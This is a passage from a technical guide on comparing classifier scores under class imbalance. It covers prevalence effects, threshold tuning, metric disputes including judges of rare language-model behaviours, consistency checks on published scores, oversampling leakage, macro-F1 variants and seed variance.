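Recall uses only the positive examples and the false-positive rate uses only the negative ones, so neither depends on how many there are of each. Precision uses both classes. Write $p$ for the prevalence, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false-positive rate. Out of $n$ examples, $pn$ are positive and the model finds $rpn$ of them. The other $(1-p)n$ are negative and the model wrongly flags $f(1-p)n$ of them. Therefore

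$$\text{precision} = \frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)f}.$$

Take a classifier with a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and test it on 10,000 examples at three prevalences.

| | 50% positive | 10% positive | 1% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 4,000 | 800 | 80 |
| False negatives | 1,000 | 200 | 20 |
| False positives | 250 | 450 | 495 |
| True negatives | 4,750 | 8,550 | 9,405 |
| Accuracy | 0.875 | 0.935 | 0.949 |
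| Precision | 0.941 | 0.640 | 0.139 |
| F1 | 0.865 | 0.711 | 0.237 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.759 | 0.680 | 0.321 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

The model is the same in every column, but as positives become rarer, its accuracy rises and its F1 falls sharply. Accuracy equals $pr+(1-p)(1-f)$, the average of 0.80 on the positives and 0.95 on the negatives, weighted by their shares, so it approaches 0.95 as positives become rare. F1 falls because the false positives nearly double while the true positives drop from 4,000 to 80. To reach 50% precision at 1% prevalence with the same recall, the model would need a false-positive rate of about 0.8%, a sixth of its actual 5%.

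If a group tests this model on data with 10% positives and copies the baseline F1 from a test with 1% positives, it will report a 47-point gain even though the model is the same. Readers can sometimes convert published scores to a common prevalence. Both calculations assume that only the mix of classes changes, but a filter that removes hard cases also changes recall and the false-positive rate.

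Models that score about the same on a balanced test can differ widely in precision and F1 when the positive class is rare. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, tested detectors of AI-generated images on 2,000 pictures of faces, half of them generated. A single detector and a system combining several detectors both had an accuracy of 0.947, with F1 scores of 0.944 and 0.948. But the single detector wrongly flagged 7 of the 1,000 real faces, while the combined system flagged 66. At 1% prevalence, the formula gives the single detector a precision of 0.565 and an F1 of about 0.69, and the combined system a precision of 0.128 and an F1 of about 0.23. The exact figures are uncertain because the single detector's results depend on only 7 false positives. Singh and colleagues also found that the real and generated images had been saved with different compression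 settings, so the detectors may partly have recognised the compression.

### Always yes and always no

A rule that ignores the input and always answers "negative" has an accuracy of $1-p$, where $p$ is the prevalence. At 1% prevalence that is 0.99, which beats the 0.949 of the classifier that finds 80 of the 100 positives, even though the rule finds none. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) use this comparison as their first example in *Performance metrics in machine learning*. They add that the rule's precision is zero divided by zero, which the software library scikit-learn reports as 0, 1 or undefined, depending on an option.

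A rule that always answers "positive" has a recall of 1 and a precision of $p$, so its F1 is

$$F1=\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

Labeling every example positive gives an F1 of 0.667 when 50% of the test set is positive, 0.182 at 10% and 0.020 at 1%. An F1 of 0.60 is worse than this baseline on a balanced test set but a strong result at 1%. MaMaDroid's published F1 of 0.99 comes from a test set that was 86% malware, where flagging every app gives 0.92.

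Always predicting the positive class and always predicting the negative class both give a balanced accuracy of 0.5 at every prevalence. In 2020, *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* found that papers most often reported accuracy, F1, precision and recall on benchmarks. Authors can calculate both rules' scores on these four metrics from the prevalence and add them to a results table without running a model.

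### Thresholds

Most classifiers give each example a score, often an estimated probability, and label it positive if the score is above a decision threshold. A lower threshold finds more positives but produces more false alarms, so recall rises and precision usually falls. Baygin and colleagues illustrate this with 2,000 simulated test examples, 10% of them positive. They chose each threshold on separate validation data and gave a missed positive 20 times the weight of a false alarm.

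| Rule for choosing the threshold | Threshold | Recall | Precision | F1 | Cost per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.500 | 0.820 | 0.603 | 0.695 | 414 |
| Highest F1 | 0.568 | 0.780 | 0.700 | 0.738 | 474 |
| Recall of at least 0.95 | 0.280 | 0.950 | 0.353 | 0.515 | 274 |

All three rows use the same model. If a paper listed the default row as the baseline and the highest-F1 row as the new method, its F1 gain of 0.043 would come only from changing the threshold. The threshold with the highest F1 is also the most expensive of the three under these costs.

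A shared threshold of 0.5 doesn't make the comparison fair, because its effect depends on the class mix in the training data. If a model's scores are accurate probabilities for the mix it was trained on, a model trained on equal numbers of both classes flags any example that is more typical of positives than of negatives. A model trained on data with 1% positives flags an example only if it is at least 99 times as typical of positives. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué, 2026) derives this for classes with bell-shaped distributions, where the decision boundary shifts by the logarithm of the class ratio. The model trained on balanced data would need a threshold of 0.99 to match the other model at 0.5. So if an earlier group discarded negatives to balance its training data and the new group kept them all, the default threshold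 gives the two models very different trade-offs between recall and precision.

In *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, Musayev (2026) measured how much the choice of decision threshold affects F1, using four kinds of model trained on 45 tasks with between 1.5 and 178 negatives per positive. For each model, Musayev picked the threshold with the best F1 on validation data, then compared test F1 at that threshold with test F1 at the default. Tuning raised test F1 by 0.059 on average, improving it in 138 of the 180 combinations of task and model and lowering it in 31.

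Musayev also tested SMOTE, which creates artificial positives by interpolating between real ones, and found an average gain of 0.076 over a plain model. But the threshold was tuned for SMOTE and left at the default for the plain model. The gains for each kind of model show how much of the improvement comes from tuning the threshold.

| Model | Gain from tuning the threshold | Gain from SMOTE and tuning | Difference |
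|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.044 | 0.005 | −0.039 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.057 | 0.036 | −0.021 |
| Random forest | 0.101 | 0.092 | −0.009 |
| Neural network | 0.035 | 0.170 | +0.135 |
| Average | 0.059 | 0.076 | +0.017 |

SMOTE improved only the neural network when compared with baselines whose thresholds had been tuned, and it made the other three models slightly worse. Comparing only with baselines at the default threshold would have shown a gain for all four.

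The effect of tuning the threshold varies a lot. On a well-known dataset of credit-card payments, where 492 of 284,807 are fraudulent, tuning changed the F1 of a random forest from 0.861 to 0.859 but raised that of logistic regression from 0.721 to 0.767, which removed a third of the gap between the two models. Across the 45 tasks, the gain was largest (0.120) with 15 to 40 negatives per positive, close to zero with fewer than 5, and 0.045 with more than 100. Musayev suspects that the validation data in the most extreme tasks contain too few positives to choose a threshold reliably, but didn't test this.

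Thirty of the 45 tasks are artificial and the other 15 come from only three sources, so 0.059 is not an estimate for real applications. Tuning the threshold for every baseline still makes sense, because it requires no retraining and Musayev found no useful way to predict which models would benefit. Errors in the models' predicted probabilities, for example, were almost unrelated to the gain.

Readers can also look for signs that a gain comes from the threshold. *RUBRIC* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to select the best artificial positives and reports higher recall and F1 with a similar ROC area. A lower threshold could produce the same pattern, so such a method needs a comparison with baselines whose thresholds were tuned in the same way.

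### What ranking measures fix

Researchers can avoid choosing a threshold by scoring how well a model ranks the examples. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and the ROC area, called ROC AUC in the RelBench scores, is the area under that curve. Average precision is the mean of the precision values calculated at each positive in the ranked list. If the list runs positive, negative, positive, the precision is 1 at the first positive and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is 0.83.

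ROC area and average precision don't depend on a threshold, so a badly chosen one can't lower a baseline's score. But only the ROC area stays the same when the prevalence changes. Baygin and colleagues ranked 100 positives and 100 negatives, then used 99 copies of each negative to bring the prevalence down to 1%. The ROC area was 0.866 both times, while average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. A random ranking has an average precision close to the prevalence, so 0.354 is still far better than chance, but it can't be compared with 0.884.

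Altman (2026) makes the same point about average precision in *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance*, a study of a rare heart condition. The condition is twice as common in one public collection of heart recordings as in another, so a model's average precision on one can't be compared with its score on the other. Altman's detector had a ROC area of 0.950 and an average precision of 0.595 on 6,713 recordings, but only 14 of these were positive, so both scores are very uncertain.

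Average precision can also mislead when a model rates examples on a scale with few steps. Some software joins the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines and reports the area below. With continuous scores, Baygin and colleagues got 0.354 from the usual formula and 0.353 from the straight-line method. After they rounded the scores to seven values, the usual formula gave 0.230 and the straight-line method gave 0.412, so two papers could report very different numbers for the same predictions.

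The ROC area stays stable as the positive class becomes rarer, but it doesn't measure how many alarms will be false. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which examines tools that predict violent crime, gives a tool with a ROC area of 0.70 an approximate precision of 70% if half of the people assessed go on to offend, 25% if a tenth do, and 10% if 3% do.

*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 11 teams built models to spot early signs of cancer in images of the oesophagus. The test set had 26,408 images, about 12% of them positive. The organisers also resampled it to one positive per 100 negatives, which is closer to the rate in routine check-ups. The winning model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.920. At the threshold that finds 90% of the positives, its precision was 0.320 on the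 full test set and 0.035 on the resampled sets, or about 28 false alarms for each correct one.

That team also had the highest average precision on the full test set, but another team had the highest typical average precision after resampling. The predictions were the same, so the top team changed because the class balance did.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) proves that when positives are much more common in one group of people than in another, average precision favours improvements in the first group. The paper therefore advises against using average precision where fairness between groups matters.

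### The dispute over a single number

*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the usual argument for F1 on imbalanced data, that F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low, so a model can't score well by giving up one for the other. Critics object that F1 leaves out the true negatives and depends on which class counts as positive. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, a model finds 40 of 50 positives and wrongly flags 20 of 950 negatives. Its F1 is 0.727, but if the larger class counts as positive, the same predictions have an F1 of 0.984. If an earlier paper doesn't say which class it counted as positive, an F1 copied from it could be either kind. The Matthews correlation uses all four counts and is 0.715 whichever class is positive.

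F1 and the Matthews correlation can also rank models differently. *Assessing Software Defection Prediction Performance* (2020) examined comparisons between classifiers that predict faults in software. Half of the F1 gaps were smaller than 0.066, and the smaller the gap, the more often the Matthews correlation led to a different conclusion. The small F1 gains that papers often claim are therefore the least likely to hold under another metric.

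Supporters of the Matthews correlation consider it the most informative single score for yes-or-no decisions. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) disputes this because the score also depends on how often a system gives each answer, and that frequency is neither good nor bad in itself.

*Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (Holzmann, 2024) proves that as positives become rarer, the classifier with the best possible F1 or Matthews correlation finds an ever smaller share of them. At very low prevalence almost every alarm is false, so the best way to raise these scores is to flag only the most obvious cases. In simulations, *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (Nikolopoulos, 2025) finds that the best thresholds for F1, the Matthews correlation and accuracy also move towards extremes as positives become rarer.

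Both papers propose new metrics with an extra parameter that limits this effect, and someone has to choose its value. Nikolopoulos also lists balanced accuracy among the unstable metrics. That seems wrong by the paper's own criterion, which is that the relative weight of recall and the false-positive rate stays stable as events become rarer, because balanced accuracy always weights the two equally.

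### Judges of rare behaviours

Developers of language models face the same dispute when they measure how often a model does something rare, such as break a safety rule. They often have another language model, called a judge, label the responses, and they must first choose between candidate judges. In December 2025, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argued that balanced accuracy is the right metric for this choice. If a model breaks the rule in a share $x$ of its responses, a judge with recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$ will report the share

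$$y = rx + f(1-x) = f + (r-f)\,x.$$

The difference the judge measures between two models is therefore the true difference multiplied by $r-f$. Balanced accuracy equals $(1+r-f)/2$, so the judge with the highest balanced accuracy shrinks true differences the least.

In one of their examples, two judges labelled 1,000 responses, of which 83 broke the rule.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found (of 83) | 63 | 47 |
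| False alarms (of 917) | 133 | 69 |
| Accuracy | 0.847 | 0.895 |
| F1 | 0.452 | 0.472 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.807 | 0.746 |

Judge B has higher accuracy and F1, but a true difference of 10 points between two models would appear as 6.1 points with judge A and 4.9 with judge B. Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices between three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that ranked the models best 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. However, they drew recall and false-positive rates at random between 0 and 1, so half of the simulated judges were worse than guessing. The simulated models also broke the rule in a quarter of their responses on average, so violations were not rare.

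The main objection to balanced accuracy, made by Jaspers and colleagues, is that it can make a screening system look more useful than it is, because even a low false-positive rate produces a prohibitive number of false alarms when positives are rare. If 1% of 10,000 responses break the rule, judge A flags about 1,510 responses, 76 of them correctly, and judge B flags about 800, 57 of them correctly. Reviewers would have to check nearly twice as many responses with judge A to find 19 more violations. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that a judge with a higher balanced accuracy can have more false alarms, and advise also looking at the counts of true and false positives and negatives.

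False alarms also weaken the argument for balanced accuracy when the only goal is to compare models. If a judge flags a share $q$ of $n$ responses, that share varies by chance with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$, and at low prevalence most of $q$ consists of false alarms. What matters for detecting a small difference is $r-f$ divided by this chance variation. At a fixed prevalence, that ratio is proportional to the Matthews correlation, which can be written as

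$$\text{MCC} = (r-f)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}.$$

Judge A has a Matthews correlation of 0.427 and judge B has 0.423, so they are about equally good at detecting a small difference. At 1% prevalence, judge B is slightly better, with 0.180 against 0.171. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy distorts differences least, but another judge may detect them more reliably when the number of responses is limited.

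Much of the wider dispute is about how bad a missed positive is compared with a false alarm. Balanced accuracy weights one point of recall the same as one point of the false-positive rate. Among 10,000 responses with 100 violations, one point of recall is one violation, and one point of the false-positive rate is 99 harmless responses. Balanced accuracy therefore counts one missed violation as much as 99 false alarms, while accuracy weights the two errors equally.

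*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* prefers the expected cost, for which the evaluator explicitly sets the weight of each kind of error. If a missed violation counts $c$ times as much as a false alarm, judge A's weighted errors on the 1,000 responses total $20c+133$ and judge B's total $36c+69$. Judge A has the lower total if $c$ is greater than 4. At 1% prevalence, judge A has the lower total only if $c$ is greater than about 36.

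### Matching the metric to the claim

Authors can settle most of these questions by first deciding what they want to claim.

| Claim about the new model | Suitable measure | What has to match or be stated |
|---|---|---|
| It ranks positives above negatives more often | ROC area | the same test examples |
| It puts more of the rare cases near the top of a list | average precision | the same prevalence and formula, with the prevalence shown as the chance level |
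| Its users will see fewer false alarms | precision at a fixed recall | the prevalence that users will face |
| It misses fewer cases | recall at a fixed false-positive rate | how the authors chose the threshold |
| It makes better decisions overall | expected cost | the cost of each error, and a threshold tuned for each model |
| It measures differences in how often something happens | recall minus false-positive rate, and the Matthews correlation | the expected prevalence and the number of responses |

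F1 is a reasonable summary if precision and recall matter about equally, provided that both models are tested at the same prevalence, use the same positive class and have thresholds tuned on validation data. Accuracy is suitable if false positives and false negatives are equally bad, but authors should also report the accuracy of always predicting the negative class.

Whichever metric they choose, authors can also publish the four counts for every model they run. Anyone who later uses one of those models as a baseline can then calculate all the threshold-based metrics in this section. The ranking metrics require the model's score for each example, which authors can share in a small file.

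## Recovering comparable scores from published results

Some old models can't be rerun because the code is lost or the data are private. If the published results are detailed enough, a reader can sometimes calculate what the model would have scored on a different test, or at least determine that its score can't be compared with the new model's.

### Converting F1 to another prevalence

F1 depends on prevalence but recall and the false-positive rate don't, so the conversion starts by recovering the false-positive rate. Write $P$ for the published precision, $R$ for recall and $p$ for the prevalence of the old test. The model's true positives make up a share $pR$ of all test examples. They are also a share $P$ of its alarms, so its false alarms make up a share $pR(1-P)/P$ of all examples. Dividing by the share of negatives, $1-p$, gives

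$$f = \frac{pR(1-P)}{P(1-p)}.$$

At a new prevalence $q$, the same model would score

$$F1 = \frac{2qR}{q(1+R)+(1-q)f}.$$

Suppose an old model has a published precision of 0.941 and recall of 0.80 on a test set that is half positive, which gives an F1 of 0.865. A new model has a reported precision of 0.70 and recall of 0.78 on a test set with 10% positives, which gives an F1 of 0.738. Anyone who copies the old score will conclude that the old model is better by almost 13 points.

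| | False-positive rate | F1 at 50% positives | F1 at 10% positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.050 | 0.865 | 0.711 |
| New model | 0.037 | 0.858 | 0.738 |

When 10% of the examples are positive, the new model is ahead by 2.7 points. At 50%, the old model is ahead by 0.6 points, which could be due to rounding in the published figures. The models tie when about a third of the examples are positive, because the old one finds slightly more positives and the new one raises fewer false alarms. A fair comparison therefore uses the prevalence that users will face.

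If the old paper doesn't state the prevalence, its accuracy $A$ may be enough to recover it:

$$p = \frac{1-A}{(1-R)+R(1-P)/P}.$$

The old model's accuracy of 0.875 gives a prevalence of 50%. Medical papers often give specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate, instead of precision. Accuracy is the average of recall and specificity weighted by class size, so with specificity $S$ the prevalence is $(A-S)/(R-S)$. Baygin and colleagues show how much rounding matters. An accuracy of 0.83, a recall of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 give a prevalence of 20%, but because the scores are rounded to two decimals, it could be anywhere from 13% to 27%. If recall is 0.91 and both specificity and accuracy are 0.90, rounding makes any prevalence possible.

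Rounding also limits how accurately scores can be converted, especially from a balanced test set to one where positives are rare. A reported precision of 0.99 on a balanced test set could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, so the false-positive rate is uncertain by a factor of three. With a recall of 0.80, the F1 at 1% positives could be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.73.

### When the conversion fails

The calculation assumes that the old model keeps its original decision threshold. That threshold was presumably chosen for a balanced test, and with 10% positives a higher one would probably give a better F1. In the simulated example from Baygin and colleagues, changing only the threshold added 4.3 points, more than the 2.7 points that separate the two models here. So 0.711 estimates the old model's F1 at its original threshold, and its best F1 on the new test may be higher.

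The calculation also assumes that neither the positives nor the negatives are harder in one test than in the other. Baygin and colleagues warn that this is rarely true in real data, because the kinds of cases and how people measure them tend to change with prevalence. A balanced medical test set might contain healthy volunteers as negatives, while a hospital's negatives are patients with similar symptoms. If the old model's false-positive rate on such patients were 0.10 instead of 0.05, its F1 at 10% positives would be 0.593.

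The old model would match the new one if its false-positive rate on the new test were 0.041 instead of 0.050. That difference is small for two different datasets, so the conversion is good evidence that the old model's 13-point lead is an artefact, but weak evidence that the new model is better. Average precision can't be converted from the published number because it depends on the model's behaviour at every threshold.

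### Checking whether the scores fit the test set

Before converting a published score, it makes sense to check that the score is possible on the test set described. With 50 positives, each one is worth 0.02 of recall. A model that finds 41 has a recall of 0.82 and one that finds 42 has 0.84, so 0.83 is impossible. A reported recall of 0.83 must come from a different test set, an average over several runs or a typing error. For scores reported to two decimals, the check stops working at about 100 positives, because every value is then possible.

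Several scores together allow a stricter check, because all of them must follow from the same counts. Baygin and colleagues describe a test with 50 positives and 150 negatives, a recall of 0.84 and a specificity of 0.94. The model must have correctly classified 42 positives and 141 negatives, so its accuracy is 183/200, or 0.915. An accuracy of 0.9133 would be impossible, though it looks plausible next to the other two scores. Accuracy must also lie between recall and specificity, since it is their weighted average, and this can be checked without knowing the size of the test set.

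Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, automated checks of whether reported scores could have come from the described test set, covering 20 metrics. For every possible number of true positives, their program calculates which numbers of true negatives would give each reported score after rounding. If no pair of whole numbers fits all the scores, they could not have come from the test set as described. The program is released as a package, *mlscorecheck* (2023), with 17 general tests and ready-made tests for some widely studied problems.

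The program also has to know how researchers averaged their scores. In cross-validation, they divide a dataset into parts called folds, and for each fold they train the model on the others and test it on that one. They can then average the scores of the folds, or add up the counts from all folds and calculate one score. When Baygin and colleagues entered averages over folds as scores from one test set, the program wrongly flagged them as inconsistent. If a paper doesn't say which method was used, Fazekas and Kovács test both and reject the scores only if neither fits. For averages over folds, their test handles only accuracy, recall, specificity and balanced accuracy.

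A failed check can't be due to chance, but it doesn't show whether the scores or the description of the test is wrong. A passed check may mean little, because rounded scores can fit several pairs of counts. With 100 positives, 900 negatives and three scores rounded to two decimals, nine pairs of counts fit one of the examples from Baygin and colleagues, but only one pair fits when the scores have four decimals.

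Fazekas and Kovács tried the method on the ten most cited papers from a survey of research on classifying skin lesions, and could test seven. Two were consistent throughout, and three had a few inconsistent sets of scores that may be typing errors. The scores in the other two did not fit the described tests. One of these papers reported accuracies higher than both recall and specificity. The other reported averages of every score over both classes, weighted by class size, which makes recall identical to accuracy. Other researchers still copy scores from these papers into their rankings.

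### Blood vessels and black borders

The same two researchers had used an earlier version of the method to explain why published scores for finding blood vessels in photographs of the retina were hard to compare. Doctors look for signs of disease in these photographs, and many groups have built models that mark which pixels belong to vessels. Most of them test on the same 20 images from DRIVE, a public dataset. The camera produces a round picture in a rectangular frame, so about 30% of the pixels lie outside the circle and are easy to recognise as non-vessel. Some authors count these pixels in their scores and others don't, and few say which they did.

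The effect is large compared with the differences between models. According to *A new baseline for retinal vessel segmentation* (2021), the same predictions have an accuracy of 0.9473 inside the circle and 0.9636 over the whole frame. The number of mistakes is the same, but the second calculation divides it by more pixels.

Since the two methods count different numbers of negatives, a consistency check can usually show which one produced a published score. Fazekas and Kovács report that about 30% of the scores in 100 papers fit neither method, and each of the rest fits only one. Most of the papers ranked models by scores that were not comparable.

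Scores based on the whole frame can be corrected to cover only the pixels inside the circle. If a model marks no vessels outside the circle, all its mistakes lie inside, so its error rate there is the published error rate divided by the circle's share of the pixels. For the predictions above, 0.0364/0.69 gives 0.0527, or an accuracy of 0.9473. The best accuracy in the corrected ranking is 0.9582. Without the correction, the same predictions have an accuracy of 0.9636 and could have appeared to beat that model, only because the black border was counted. The correction doesn't help with scores that fit neither method, since nobody knows which pixels they include.

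### Oversampling before the split

The retinal scores could be corrected because the models' predictions were sound and only the counting differed. If test examples leak into training, the predictions themselves are misleading, and a reader can detect the problem but cannot correct the scores.

For example, a public dataset used in research on premature birth contains recordings of the electrical activity of the womb from 300 pregnancies, of which 38 ended early. Because these positive cases are so rare, many groups oversampled them by adding artificial positives with SMOTE or a similar method. If researchers do this before they split the data, some of the artificial examples in the training set will be near copies of real positives in the test set, and others will end up in the test set themselves.

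Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, showed how much oversampling before the split can inflate scores. They labelled 10% of 10,000 random points positive at random, so there was nothing to learn. A classifier still reached a ROC area of 0.95 when they applied SMOTE before the split, compared with 0.48 when they applied it after the split and only to the training data.

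They then found 24 machine-learning studies of the birth recordings and suspected this mistake in 11 of them. They rebuilt all 11, first with oversampling before the split and then with oversampling after it. The table shows ROC areas, in percent, for the seven studies that had published them.

| Model and year | Published | Rebuilt, oversampling before the split | Rebuilt, correct order | Correct order, best tuned oversampling |
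|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, 2013 | 92.0 | 96.6 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| AdaBoost, 2015 | 98.6 | 96.1 | 57.4 | 58.2 |
| Random forest, 2015 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 47.0 | 52.3 |
| Support vector machine, 2016 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| Neural network, 2016 | 94.0 | 95.6 | 50.7 | 52.1 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis, 2018 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 62.4 | 65.3 |
| Random forest, early recordings, 2020 | 88.8 | 91.7 | 51.9 | 55.1 |

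Models that had seemed nearly perfect turned out to be slightly better than guessing, or no better. The other four studies had published accuracies, and their ROC areas with oversampling in the correct order were between 0.47 and 0.57. Vandewiele and colleagues had to fill in some missing details of the original methods, but did so as favourably as they could. One of the few studies they considered sound had reached a ROC area of only 0.60, up from 0.57. Oversampling in the correct order still helped a little in all 11 cases.

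Rebuilding 11 studies meant programming more than 50 different measurements of the signal. A consistency check can raise the same suspicion from a few published numbers. One paper on this dataset gave an accuracy of 0.9447, a recall of 0.9139 and a specificity of 0.9733, averaged over five folds. The formula for prevalence gives

$$\frac{0.9447-0.9733}{0.9139-0.9733} \approx 0.48,$$

although only 12.7% of the recordings are positive. The authors had mentioned that oversampling raised the number of positives to 244, without saying whether they also tested on the artificial ones. With 244 positives and 262 negatives, the prevalence is 48%.

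Fazekas and Kovács confirmed this with their exact test. None of the 918 ways to distribute 38 positives and 262 negatives over five folds could have produced the three scores. With 244 positives, they found a distribution that could. This rules out ordinary cross-validation on the real recordings, though it doesn't prove how the published scores were computed. A new model with a correctly measured ROC area of 0.65 would look much worse than those scores, so the only fair baseline is the earlier model rerun with the steps in the correct order.

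### Two formulas called macro F1

F1 is defined for one class at a time, so results with more than two classes also require a choice of how to combine the per-class scores. Macro F1 is meant to give every class equal weight, but Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under this name. One averages the F1 scores of the classes, while the other averages precision and recall over the classes and then calculates F1 from those two averages.

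Suppose a test set has 1,000 examples of class A and 100 of class B. A model labels 100 of the A examples as A and everything else as B.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Class B | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.18 |

The first formula gives 0.18 and the second gives 0.55. The model is right in 200 of 1,100 cases, or 18%.

Opitz and Burst proved that the second formula never gives a lower score than the first, and that the two agree only if precision equals recall in every class. The gap can approach 0.5. The formulas can also rank models differently. In one of their examples, favouring one class more heavily raises a model's score from 0.50 to 0.55 by the second formula but lowers it from 0.49 to 0.48 by the first. They recommend the first formula because the second rewards models with lopsided errors. *A Closer Look at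 Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection* (2024) adds that the second formula is harder to interpret because it multiplies the precision of one class by the recall of another. It cites papers that used the second formula as late as 2022.

Readers can often tell which formula a paper used if it also reports macro precision and macro recall. If the F1 computed from those two numbers matches the published macro F1, the paper probably used the second formula. If the published value is lower, the paper used the first. If it is higher by more than rounding can explain, it fits neither. Converting a score from one formula to the other requires the scores for each class.

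Other averages are also called F1. Baygin and colleagues compared several on one set of predictions for three classes with 800, 150 and 50 examples. Macro F1 by the first formula was 0.707. Weighted F1, which weights each class by its size, was 0.888. Micro F1, which first adds up the counts of all classes, was 0.890, the same as accuracy. Macro F1 can also change when a filter removes every example of a rare class from the test set. In a small example from the same guide, it was 0.667 when the software ignored the missing class and 0.444 when the software counted that class as zero.

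### F1 across folds

Even for a single class, cross-validation scores can be averaged in several ways. Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, trained a text classifier on a task with 1% positives and tested it on four folds.

| Fold | Positives | True positives | False positives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
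| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 100% | 89% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 24% | 100% | 38% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 38% | 75% | 50% |

Averaging the F1 scores of the four folds gives 69%. Averaging precision and recall over the folds gives 60% and 94%, which combine to an F1 of 73%. Adding up the counts from all folds gives 14 true positives, 19 false positives and one missed positive, for an F1 of 28/48, or 58%. A paper that used the second method could therefore claim a gain of 15 points over a copied baseline that used the third, even if the predictions were the same.

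If the model predicts no positives in some fold, precision is undefined there. In a second example from Forman and Scholz, the average F1 was 67% when they counted such a fold as zero and 89% when they skipped it. Skipping the fold is an easy mistake to make, because a program may do it after an error without a warning.

Forman and Scholz compared ways of computing F1 in cross-validation by simulating it a million times with a classifier whose true F1 they had set. Only the F1 computed from true positives, false positives and false negatives summed over all folds was almost unbiased, so they recommend it. Averaging the F1 scores of the folds also favours models that produce more false positives, since a model that predicts few positives is more likely to predict none in some fold and score zero there.

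For the ROC area they recommend the opposite, averaging over the folds. Each fold has a different trained model, so a score of 0.7 from one may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. In their example, averaging over the folds gave 92%, but ranking all the examples together gave 80%. WEKA, a popular software package at the time, used different methods in two of its interfaces.

An author comparing a new model with an old F1 from cross-validation can't change how the earlier group averaged, but can use the new model's counts to calculate its score in every plausible way. If the lowest of these scores still beats the old one, the choice of average doesn't explain the gain. If only the highest does, the author needs to find out which method the old paper used before claiming a gain.

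## Whether a gain exceeds chance and what it lets an author claim

Two equally good models can still score differently after researchers match their data, tuning and metric. The test examples might suit one of them, or one might have had a lucky training run or hyperparameter search.

### How far chance moves a score

A test set is a sample, and another sample of the same size would give a somewhat different score. The formula for chance variation in the share of responses that a judge flags applies equally to recall, with the positives as the sample. For a recall of 0.80 on 50 positives, it gives a standard error of

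$$\sqrt{0.8\cdot 0.2/50} = 0.057,$$

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, or about 11 points. The true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.91. Adding negatives to the test set doesn't narrow this range. A margin of one point would take about 6,100 positives.

Scores also vary between training runs, because the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. If a method's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of ten runs is on average $1.54\sigma$ above the mean. A group that compares its best of ten runs with one run of an equally good baseline will therefore report an average gain of that size, and will score higher ten times out of eleven.

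Reporting the mean of the ten runs removes this bias, but the baseline's score still depends on the luck of a single run. The gap between the two scores then has a standard deviation of $1.05\sigma$, compared with $1.41\sigma$ when each model is run once. Running each model ten times reduces it to $0.45\sigma$, so the baseline needs repeated runs as much as the new model does.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much different sources of chance change a model's score. On five tasks, from classifying photographs to predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule, they trained 200 models for each source while holding the others fixed. Redrawing the training and test examples changed the scores most. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as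 changing the data order or repeating the hyperparameter search. The total variation was about as large as the gains between successive state-of-the-art results, and the common practice of rerunning a model with a few seeds captures only a small part of it.

When researchers fine-tune large language models, changing the seed can shift scores by more than the sampling error of the test set. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, adapted a model to reason in Greek and trained the same configuration three times, changing only the seed. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions. That range of 7.7 points was larger than the effect of any change they had made to the data or recipe, and larger than the margin of about 3.4 points from sampling the questions. The model from the low-scoring run often failed to give its answer in the requested format.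 Three runs are too few to show how often this happens, but a group that had trained once per recipe could easily have mistaken the effect of the seed for an effect of the recipe.

When models are not retrained, the choice of test examples is the main source of chance. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that interpret images and video, ran one model three times with different seeds, always taking the most probable next token. The standard deviation was below 0.5 points on every task measured. Because all three runs used the same questions, this shows that the model gets nearly the same score each time on those questions, but not whether another model is better.

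### How many runs a method claim needs

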